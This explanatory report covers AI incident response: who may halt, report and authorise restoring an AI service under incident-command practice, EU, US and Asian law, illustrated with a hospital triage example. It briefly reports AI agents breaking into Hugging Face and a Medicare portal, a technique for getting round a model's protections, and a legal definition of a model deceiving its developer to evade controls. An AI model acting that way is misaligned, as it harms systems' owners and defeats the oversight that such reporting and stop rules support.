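# Escalation in AI incident response: who should have the authority to restore service

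## What it means to stop, report and restore an AI service

AI incident response is the work organisations do when an AI system causes harm or misbehaves. Its routines come largely from computer security and the running of large online services, where engineers have long dealt with break-ins and outages. The work includes halting or limiting the system, telling the people who need to know, and later deciding whether the system may run again. Public debate has focused mostly on the halt, under the name "kill switch". The decision to resume has received far less attention, although every temporary stop ends with it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, observes that current legal provisions on halting AI almost entirely neglect how a system is restored.

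### The parties

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or behaves in a way that could cause it. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses a narrower definition, in which an "AI incident" involves actual harm and an event with only potential harm is an "AI hazard". That distinction is useful for statistics but less useful to the person on duty, who often has to act before anyone knows whether harm has occurred. A near miss is an incident in which serious harm was possible but did not occur.

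The operator is the organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, that runs an AI system in its own work. The vendor is the company that develops or supplies the system or the model beneath it. There may be several vendors in a chain, as when a hospital buys an application from a software firm that rents a model from an AI laboratory. The EU's AI Act uses different terms. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, the organisation that uses the system is the "deployer" and the supplier is the "provider", while "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors.

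A regulator is a public body with legal power over the system or the sector that uses it. An internal committee is a group inside the operator or vendor, such as a risk board, that reviews staff decisions. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued joint guidance in 2025 that offers hospitals a model for such a committee. The guidance recommends governance groups that bring together clinical, IT and risk management staff, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*.

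### Stopping, notifying and restoring

The power to stop a system, the duty to notify others and the authority to restore it can belong to different people, but people who write incident plans often treat them as one.

An organisation can give many people the power to stop a service. Perez's simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The danger is obvious, pressing the button takes no expertise, and anyone present may do it. That doesn't give passengers the authority to restart the escalator. Having a button also doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, a man's clothing caught in an escalator, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. On Perez's account, a switch is only equipment, while stopping is an institutional practice that depends on who may act, on what evidence,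 and whose knowledge counts.

Notification means telling another party about an incident without handing over the decision, while escalation means handing the decision to someone with more authority or a wider view. Usage of these terms also varies. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, reserves "escalation" for adding resources or time and uses "elevation" for bringing in higher management. Over-escalation means sending up decisions that staff could have made locally, and under-escalation means failing to send up decisions that they could not make locally.

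Restoration means returning a stopped or restricted system to full or partial use. Restoration authority is the recognised power to allow this. It is a form of local authority when the people who run the service hold it and can use it without prior approval. The authority may come with return conditions, which are tests or changes that somebody must complete before the system runs again.

An incident plan can easily blur the difference between notifying people and asking their permission. If a plan says "inform the vendor and the risk board before returning to service", an engineer on the night shift could read that as an instruction to send two emails or to wait for two replies. The Joint Commission guidance, as the law firm Duane Morris summarises it, includes a process for reporting AI errors to leadership and vendors. A hospital could follow that advice exactly and still not know whether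 leadership or the vendor has to agree before the tool goes back on.

### From detection to review

An incident runs through detection, containment, diagnosis, fix, validation, restoration and review, though seldom in so neat an order.

Detection is often the weak step in responding to AI incidents. Ordinary monitoring covers things like network faults and failed logins. In a post on its security blog, Microsoft points to other signals, such as strange output patterns or a jump in user reports, and warns that organisations that don't track them may first learn of an incident from customers or social media.

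Containment means keeping the harm from spreading. Responders can sometimes do this without shutting down the whole service, and Microsoft mentions disabling a feature, filtering content and throttling access. They can also act before they have a full explanation. In *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running software services, engineers recommend "generic mitigations", blunt measures such as going back to the previous release, which responders can take once they know roughly where the fault lies. Containment is harder with AI agents because they act through other software, and switching an agent off does not recall the emails it has sent. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for agents, notes that their side effects pile up across steps and tools.

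During diagnosis, responders look for the cause, which in an AI system could be in many places. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists models, data, prompts, outputs, retrieval sources and tool permissions among the things to examine and, where necessary, quarantine. Investigators also want to preserve evidence, which can conflict with restoring service quickly. The fix may arrive in stages. Microsoft aims to block known bad inputs within the first hour and widen the protection over the next 24 hours. Changes to the model, or to the classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, come later.

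Validation means checking that the fix works. NIST advises organisations to verify a restored system before it goes back online, and to tell everyone with recovery duties which authorisations each step requires. Each organisation decides in its own plan who gives those authorisations. After restoration, the organisation reviews the incident and records what happened and what it will change.

Google and NIST differ on whether to restore a service before fixing the cause of the failure. Google's engineers mitigate before finding the cause, so a service can be back on an older version hours before anyone knows what broke. NIST advises fixing root causes before a system returns to production. The difference makes sense because NIST has intruders in mind, and they may still have a way in until the root causes are fixed.

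Google's own workbook describes a release that was restarted before anyone had found the cause of the problem. On 22 May 2017 a developer noticed that a new version of the software behind the Google Home speaker was fetching certain files far too often, and he stopped its release at 25% of users. Colleagues wrongly traced the problem to a known bug, obtained a larger server quota to absorb the extra traffic, and restarted the release. Users began to get error messages, a further increase in quota seemed to fix them, and the release continued. It reached every device on Saturday 3 June, and half of users' requests failed over the weekend. Google's reviewers concluded that the team should have held the release after the first mitigation until it had found the root cause. They also faulted the team for never declaring an incident, which meant that nobody had formally taken charge.

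### The incident commander

The incident commander takes charge. The role comes from the Incident Command System, which firefighters set up in 1968 to manage wildfires and which software companies later adapted. At Google, whoever declares the incident typically becomes commander. The commander coordinates the response, fills every role not yet delegated, and usually appoints an operations lead to work on the technical problem and a communications lead to keep everyone else informed.

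Rank matters little in this scheme. In one Google outage, a London engineer who had declared the incident handed command to a colleague in Seattle because the colleague had more experience with Google's procedure for managing incidents. In another, after lightning struck near a Belgian data centre, the storage team's on-call engineer kept command because that team could best see how customers were affected. Microsoft similarly says that the commander need not be the deepest technical expert, so long as everyone understands who decides.

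A commander can also decide when an incident is over. In the same workbook, PagerDuty, which makes on-call software, describes a ten-hour fault in its time servers in October 2017. An engineer changed the configuration at 5:33 in the morning. The commander then confirmed with the engineer responsible for each dependent service that it had recovered, and closed the incident at 6:13. The authority to restore service was almost purely local, and this worked because PagerDuty ran the servers it was repairing and its engineers could see whether the clocks agreed. A commander whose company rents its AI model from another company may have neither advantage.

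### Why an AI service is harder to bring back

Users can easily see when an ordinary outage begins and ends, so people rarely argue over whether the service is back. When ChatGPT went down on a Saturday in July 2026, thousands of users reported that they could not log in or send prompts, and Gulf News' *ChatGPT is back* reported the recovery after OpenAI confirmed it.

An AI system can also work badly while it is still running. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had become worse, although it stayed available. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. At first the company could not tell the complaints from normal variation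 in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problem. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing. The instruction to be brief had gone through weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. When tests have missed a fault, passing them again is weak evidence that the fault has been fixed.

A fix may also work only most of the time, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. If a fault still appears in one request out of a hundred, a batch of 50 test requests will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Testers need about 300 clean results in a row to cut the chance of missing it to 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and even that assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. Microsoft therefore recommends watch periods after each stage of a fix instead of a single passed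 test. When the quality of Claude's answers fell in September 2025, Anthropic announced fixes on 12 September and kept the incident open until the 17th (*Model output quality*, 2025). Part of the validation thus happens on real users after restoration, and whoever authorises the return also authorises that trial.

An operator can stop using any AI system, but it can restore only one that the vendor still supplies and that no regulator has forbidden. Restoring a system therefore requires the operator, vendor and regulator all to agree, or at least not to object. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check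 nationality in real time. Customers who had built on Fable 5 had no way to restore it. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked response playbooks that fit these supply chains third among the most cost-effective projects in AI security.

### Kinds of restoration

Turning a service back on can mean several different things. One is an unchanged restart, with the same system and settings, which is reasonable if the alarm was false or the cause lay elsewhere. The Google Home team in effect did this when it resumed the same release with a bigger quota.

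Rollback returns the service to an earlier version that was working acceptably. Anthropic rolled back changes twice in the Claude Code episode, when it restored the longer reasoning default and when it removed the instruction to be brief. Rollback is quick and needs little diagnosis, but it depends on someone having kept the old version, which for a rented model is up to the vendor.

A system can also return with fewer functions or to fewer users. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, after government approval on 26 June.

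Fable 5 returned to the general public on 1 July with a new classifier. The government had acted after learning of a technique for getting round the model's protections, and Anthropic trained the classifier to block it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests than before. A service restored this way is a changed product, and users who were content with the old one may find it worse.

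Finally, the operator can restore the service without turning the system back on, by replacing it with another model or with people. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout June, so customers could switch to them. This is the only option that doesn't require the vendor's consent, provided the operator has kept the staff or a second contract. However, a substitute model has not been used for the task before, so it needs its own validation.

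### A hospital inbox

A hospital group might use a vendor's model to sort patients' online portal messages by urgency, with nurses working from the top of the list down. One morning a nurse scrolls further than usual and finds a message about chest pain beneath a long run of refill requests, then two more like it. Nothing has crashed, and the vendor's status page shows normal service.

One misplaced message would have been weak evidence of a fault, because tools like this miss some messages even when they are working normally. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested AI triage on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. No tool or combination of tools was accurate enough to work without clinicians. One that caught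 85.5% of the hazards still missed 12 for every thousand messages, and it raised 729 alerts. The hospital's model ranks messages instead of flagging them, so a message at the bottom can stay there. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) mentions health systems that require a reply within 72 hours whatever the urgency, but that is too slow for someone with chest pain.

Several people could stop the sorting. The nurse can ignore it and read her inbox in order of arrival. Her manager may be able to switch it off for the clinic, and the IT department for the whole group. The vendor can disable it for every hospital it serves. Stopping is also risky because the messages keep coming and the group may no longer have enough staff to read them all promptly.

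The other clinics need to hear about the fault quickly because they use the same ranking. So do the clinicians responsible for the patients who waited, and the vendor, whose other customers may have the same fault without knowing it. The group's AI governance committee will expect a report. The event is a near miss if the nurse acted in time to prevent harm, but if a patient was seriously harmed, it may be a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, which sets deadlines for reporting it.

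By early afternoon the vendor writes that it has fixed the problem, which an overnight update caused. The nurse knows what the inbox should look like. Her manager, who switched the sorting off, has a queue growing by the hour. The vendor's engineers know what they changed but have never seen these patients' messages, and the committee next meets in nine days. Any of them might be the right one to approve turning the sorting back on.

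## Reporting duties: who must tell whom, and how fast

Before anyone at the hospital approves turning the message sorting back on, the law may require some of the parties to report the fault. The reporting laws differ in who must report, what triggers a report and how soon it is due. None of them requires waiting for a reply from the report's recipient before restoring a service.

### The chain in the EU's AI Act

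The reporting chain for "high-risk" systems starts with the operator. The label covers the uses the Act regulates most closely, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, from the same online edition of the Act, an operator must act if it has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must inform the vendor or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and it must suspend use. If the operator identifies a "serious incident", it must immediately tell the vendor first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the vendor, it takes over the vendor's duty to report.

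A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened, so a near miss doesn't count, although it may give the operator reason to suspend the system and report a risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives an example of indirect harm close to the hospital's case, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses a condition.

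The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the vendor to report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The vendor has at most 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several member states.

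It is less clear when the reporting period starts. Under the Act, it starts when the vendor "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. One paragraph of the draft guidance refers only to the vendor's awareness, and another mentions both the vendor and the deployer. If a hospital knew about a problem for a week before telling its vendor, the vendor might have fifteen days left or only eight.

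Some incidents are reported under other rules or to a different regulator. If the system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and injuries to patients fall under the rules for medical devices. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the same limit applies in other sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules. A vendor that built both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it usually reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

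### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Operators don't yet have to report under Article 26, which is in the third of those sections. The Omnibus did not change the starting date of the chapter that contains Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists a starting date of 2 August 2026, and the site's *Article 26* lists the two later dates.

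On paper, the vendor already has a duty to report and the operator does not. But the vendor's duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect will stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A cautious vendor might report anyway. Until December 2027, a regulator would have a weak case for punishing a vendor that did not.

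The European Commission's guidelines on incident reporting don't seem to be final. The EU AI Act required them by 2 August 2025, but the draft appeared in September, and the Commission took comments on it until 7 November. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a legal update from August, covers the Commission's new guidelines on high-risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on incident reporting. The draft's readings of Article 73 are therefore provisional.

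One EU duty is fully in force. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines like those of Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Lawyers disagree about which incidents the duty covers. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required that report but may not require one for the next such incident. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report, because nobody died and no infrastructure failed.

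### Preserving evidence and restoring service

Article 73(6) requires a vendor to investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But if the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the vendor must inform the competent authorities of this before going ahead.

The rule's literal wording limits investigations but not repairs. Under the draft guidance's broader interpretation, "any change that could negatively affect the assessment" requires prior notice. Vendors should consider whether a change alters components directly involved in the incident, for instance through software updates or configuration changes, removes data that investigators need, or makes it harder to reconstruct the order of events. Almost every quick repair to an AI system does at least one of these things, including rolling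 back an update, giving the model a new instruction, or adding a filter. Even restarting an agent without changing it could wipe the working memory that would explain what it did.

Quick repair therefore conflicts with preserving evidence. Microsoft blocks known bad inputs within the first hour, which changes the configuration long before most vendors would have drafted a report. In the hospital example, the vendor had deployed its fix by early afternoon, before anyone knew whether a patient had been harmed. If one of the patients with chest pain turned out two days later to have had a heart attack, the event would become a serious incident after the vendor had already changed the system. The vendor might not have broken the rule, which governs what happens after a report, but the evidence could still be gone.

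Article 73(6) need not delay a fix for long, because it requires the vendor to inform the authority but not to wait for an answer. A vendor can save a copy of the faulty version with its settings and logs, tell the authority what it is about to change, and then make the change. This might take minutes for a vendor that keeps old versions. The vendor's lawyers may still mistake the duty to inform for a need for permission and hold back a working fix.

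A saved copy of the model is also incomplete evidence, because an AI system's behaviour can depend on documents it retrieves and on other companies' services. The operator holds some of the missing evidence, which is why Article 26 will require it to keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months. The law gives little detail beyond this. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that none fully sets out what responders must preserve after a stop.

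The Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna warns that after a serious incident, a company can't simply switch the tool off, delete the wrong output and carry on after a restart. It recommends a procedure that names who assesses the event, who contacts the vendor, who secures the data and logs, and who decides to suspend use. The list doesn't include who decides to resume use.

### State laws in the United States

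According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California joined them in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The law applies to developers of the largest AI models and places no duties on operators such as hospitals and banks.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours, and must tell an appropriate authority such as the police or a public safety agency. The definition covers four kinds of event:

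- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

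New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Reports go to the state, and the law creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same deadline and start date. Fischer and Presta note that both laws use essentially California's definition, and that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met it. The misranked inbox would fall far outside that definition, even if a patient had died, unless the model had escaped its developer's control.

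There is no federal equivalent. The AI Incident Reporting Act remains a proposal, and at the end of November 2026 Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. A 2024 bill with a similar name would have had NIST study the need for voluntary reporting, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Staged reports in finance and cybersecurity

European finance has a more developed system under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must report major technology incidents to their supervisor in three stages. The first notification is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and the firm must send an updated report once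 it has recovered its regular activities. The final report is due within a month of the last intermediate one.

Under that last requirement, the supervisor learns that the service is back after the firm has restored it. The supervisor may offer feedback and discuss remedies, but the firm remains fully responsible for handling the incident. The firm, as operator, also files the report, and its technology suppliers must help it under their contracts, whereas under the AI Act the vendor files the main report using what the operator has told it.

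Reporting rules fit AI faults imperfectly because they were developed in response to outages and break-ins. A credit model that begins to misjudge applicants while every system stays up might not count as a technology incident.

Software makers must report in similar stages under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. According to Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026), they have 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to supply the details, and they file a final report afterwards. These rules began to apply on 11 September 2026. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that they cover severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products already on the market.

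| Law and its status in December 2026 | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient's say over restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5): applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Operator tells vendor, then importer or distributor and national authority | Serious incident, or a risk in normal use | Immediately for an incident; without undue delay for a risk | None. The operator must suspend use if there is a risk, and the article doesn't say who ends the suspension |
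| EU AI Act, Article 73: in force on paper, but the definition of high-risk is postponed | Vendor tells national authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Serious incident with a likely causal link | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | None from the report itself, though the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: in force | Developer of the most powerful general-purpose models tells the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | None |
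| California SB 53: in force | Developer of the largest models tells the Office of Emergency Services, or police or a safety agency if danger is imminent | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | None |
| New York RAISE Act: from the start of 2027 | Developer of the largest models tells the state | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | None |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act: in force | Financial firm tells its supervisor | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classification and within 24 of awareness; then 72 hours; then a month | None; the supervisor may advise |
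| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting rules in force | Manufacturer tells the national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report | None |
| US AI Incident Reporting Act: proposal | No duty yet | None yet | None yet | None |

The last column describes only the report itself. Some recipients have separate powers to halt or withdraw a system, and a report may prompt them to act. According to Perez, however, US state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure without giving anyone the power to interrupt a running system.

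### Several clocks at once

One event can trigger several of these duties. Suppose an attacker exploits a hole in a vendor's installed software and makes a bank's AI agent leak customer records and block payments. The bank has to notify its financial supervisor, perhaps within four hours, and the data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The software vendor must give an early warning within 24 hours. If the developer of the underlying model thinks its model contributed to serious harm, it must write to the AI Office. One report can also lead to another. Under the draft guidance on Article 73, a severe disruption that a vendor has already reported under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and it can't be reversed.

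The objection to these reporting duties is that they take people away from the repair. The few engineers who can explain what happened are also the ones fixing it, and each authority has its own form and reporting threshold.

The usual reply is that the first report can be incomplete. Article 73(5) explicitly allows this, and the finance and cybersecurity rules are built around it. A communications lead can send a few lines while the operations lead works on the fault. Waiting for complete information can also delay the report too long. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

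The reply is mostly right, though it is hardly needed for the AI Act's own deadlines, because a 15-day limit can't delay a repair that takes an afternoon. Only the shortest deadlines, of four and 24 hours, are likely to pass while engineers are still working. Even when a report can be incomplete, somebody still has to decide whether the event meets each threshold, such as whether the incident was major and whether the AI system caused the harm or a person misused it. Those questions go back to the same few engineers, and a small operator may have only one person doing everything at night. Under the draft guidance, companies should send an initial report when they don't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible, which helps a little.

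The four-hour clock also gives firms a reason to delay classifying an incident, because the clock starts only when they classify it. The limit of 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident keeps that delay short.

### One system, one cause

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance assumes a single system failing on a single occasion. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which responded to each other and raised prices without any agreement between the sellers, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.

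The draft is slightly broader than they suggest. It accepts indirect causes, and it counts a malfunction as causal if the harm would not have occurred without it. Two trading systems that triggered each other would both meet that test. The test fails when many systems each contribute a little. If ten pricing algorithms push prices up together and any nine would have done the same, none of them counts as a cause. Even where the test works, a vendor that looks only at its own system may find it performing as designed and reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. A vendor that tests its system alone before restoring service would also not reproduce a fault that occurs only when the system interacts with others.

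Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticise the draft for offering users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to report. The EU has since filled part of that gap. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the channels the AI Office has opened, including a complaints tool and an anonymous inbox for whistleblowers. The inbox is for people with a professional connection to the AI's suppliers, which the nurse who found the chest-pain messages does not have. She could file a complaint under her own name, but it would have to allege a breach of the Act, and ranking messages badly may not be one.

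## Legal powers to stop an AI system and to allow its return

An authority that receives an incident report needs a separate legal power to order the system shut down. Few AI laws grant this power, and those that do focus on stopping the system rather than on allowing its return.

### Perez's forty instruments

The broadest evidence is Perez's comparison of forty AI governance instruments in *The Law of Stop*. They are national, regional and international texts whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, technical standards, and frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that forbid a particular output, such as intimate deepfakes. For each instrument, Perez recorded whether it gives a public authority the power to order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires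 the builder to make halting possible.

Seven of the forty contain at least one of these in binding form: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law is a marginal case. It requires a vendor to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

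The figure of seven out of forty understates how common binding stop orders are among the instruments where one might be expected. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and about a dozen more are standards, pledges or company policies that nobody would expect to contain a binding order. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen have one. Perez found no instrument of any kind that sets out who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence, so this finding holds however the instruments are counted. However, Perez left out sector-specific law, where a hospital or a bank may still find a restart rule.

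Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard requires developers to describe a rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint, but not who orders it. California's PAUSE Act, which was not enacted, would have paused a companion chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator reviewed the exchange. The bill was the only American proposal in the survey to name a person who could end a stop, and it defined the moderator as an employee or agent of the company running the chatbot.

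### The EU AI Act, actor by actor

The Act divides responsibility for stopping an AI system among the person who oversees it, the operator, the vendor, national authorities and the European Commission. The private parties' duties are in the postponed chapter, but the powers of the authorities and the Commission are elsewhere and have applied since August 2026.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires vendors to build high-risk systems so that the operator's assigned overseer can interrupt them through a "stop" button or something similar, and so that the system halts "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. Perez points out that no public authority has any power over the button. The article doesn't cover restarting the system. Since the button is a tool for the operator's staff, the natural reading is that the operator also decides when to restart the system, but that is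 an inference.

An operator that has suspended use under Article 26(5) may presumably resume once it no longer has reason to see a risk. Knowing that the risk has gone is difficult, because operators monitor a system against the vendor's instructions for use, and Perez notes that the Act gives them no independent means of finding a risk that the instructions don't mention. If these rules covered the hospital's sorting tool, the manager who switched it off could lawfully switch it on again after reading the vendor's email. Article 26(5) would not require her to test the tool first, obtain the vendor's agreement or wait to hear from the authority she had notified.

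Under Article 20, a vendor that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must tell its distributors and, where applicable, operators. The text at least implies that these measures can end once the system conforms. The vendor judges conformity itself, so it can presumably re-enable a disabled system without asking anyone, although an operator could still leave it off.

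Responsibility can also move away from the company that can make the repair. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the vendor's duties. The original vendor must then give that firm information and technical access, but the Act requires this help mainly for proving conformity. A software house that has rebranded another company's system could therefore be legally responsible for correcting a fault in a model it can't open.

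National authorities have the strongest powers. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaches the Act, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority itself must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. Article 82 extends these powers to high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 extends them to systems with formal defects such as a missing CE marking.

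The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of the ban's duration. Other countries then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system falls under one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If no one objects in time, the ban counts as justified. If anyone does, the Commission evaluates the ban under the EU AI Act's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024), and the country must withdraw it if the Commission finds it unjustified. But the procedure examines whether the authority was right to stop the system, not whether the vendor has since repaired it. A vendor with a working repair has a good argument that it has done what the authority asked, but it must make that argument to the same authority, which has no deadline for answering.

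In December 2026, authorities also have few grounds for using these powers. Under Article 79, they must find a breach of a rule that already applies, and the rules that apply so far are mainly the outright prohibitions and the transparency duties.

Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission tell a vendor to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The article's heading uses the word "request", but a vendor that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article has no rule on ending the restriction. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice also agree to withhold or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its risks unacceptable.

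### Vietnam, Korea and China

According to Perez, Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping a system more completely than any other national instrument. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and vendors to rectify, temporarily suspend or recall the system and to notify the authorities. State agencies can also demand temporary suspension, recall or reassessment whenever necessary, without waiting to see whether the company acts. Operators have to record the incident, report it and help with the repair, but the article doesn't require them to suspend use, as the EU's law will. "Temporary" implies that somebody will end the suspension, and "reassessment" suggests how, but the article doesn't specify who decides or what test the system must pass.

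Korea has two acts with different triggers. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, operator or service provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. A company could therefore receive a request from a ministry that has never dealt with its system, and Perez doubts that the arrangement would work in a real emergency. It would also be hard to find out which ministry could end the shutdown. The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to cease or correct a violation after an investigation. That order would presumably end once the minister judged that the company had corrected the violation sufficiently.

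China's rules mainly concern content. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the cause, for example by further training the model. Regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures on human-like AI services, such as companion apps, took effect in July. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to store the relevant records. The 2026 measures are the only one of the seven laws to require record-keeping when a service is stopped. Neither set of measures contains a procedure for restoring a stopped service.

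| Provision | Who stops the system | What the text contains on ending the stop | Who could end it, by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | Operator's assigned overseer | Nothing | Operator |
| EU, Article 26(5) | Operator | Nothing | Operator, once it no longer sees a risk |
| EU, Article 20 | Vendor | Conformity as the goal | Vendor |
| EU, Articles 79 to 83 | National authority, or a company on its instruction | Stated duration; withdrawal if the Commission finds the ban unjustified | The authority, after a repair |
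| EU, Article 93 | Vendor, at the Commission's demand | Nothing | Commission |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer or vendor; state agency | Suspension is "temporary"; agency may require reassessment | Whoever suspended it |
| Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60 | Company, at the request of an agency head | Nothing | That agency, or the company once harm is no longer imminent |
| Korea, AI Act, Article 40 | Company, on the minister's order | Correction as the goal | Minister |
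| China, 2023 measures | Provider; regulator | Correction as the goal | Provider for its own stop; regulator for an order |
| China, 2026 measures | Provider; regulator | Nothing specific | Provider for its own stop; regulator for an order |

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

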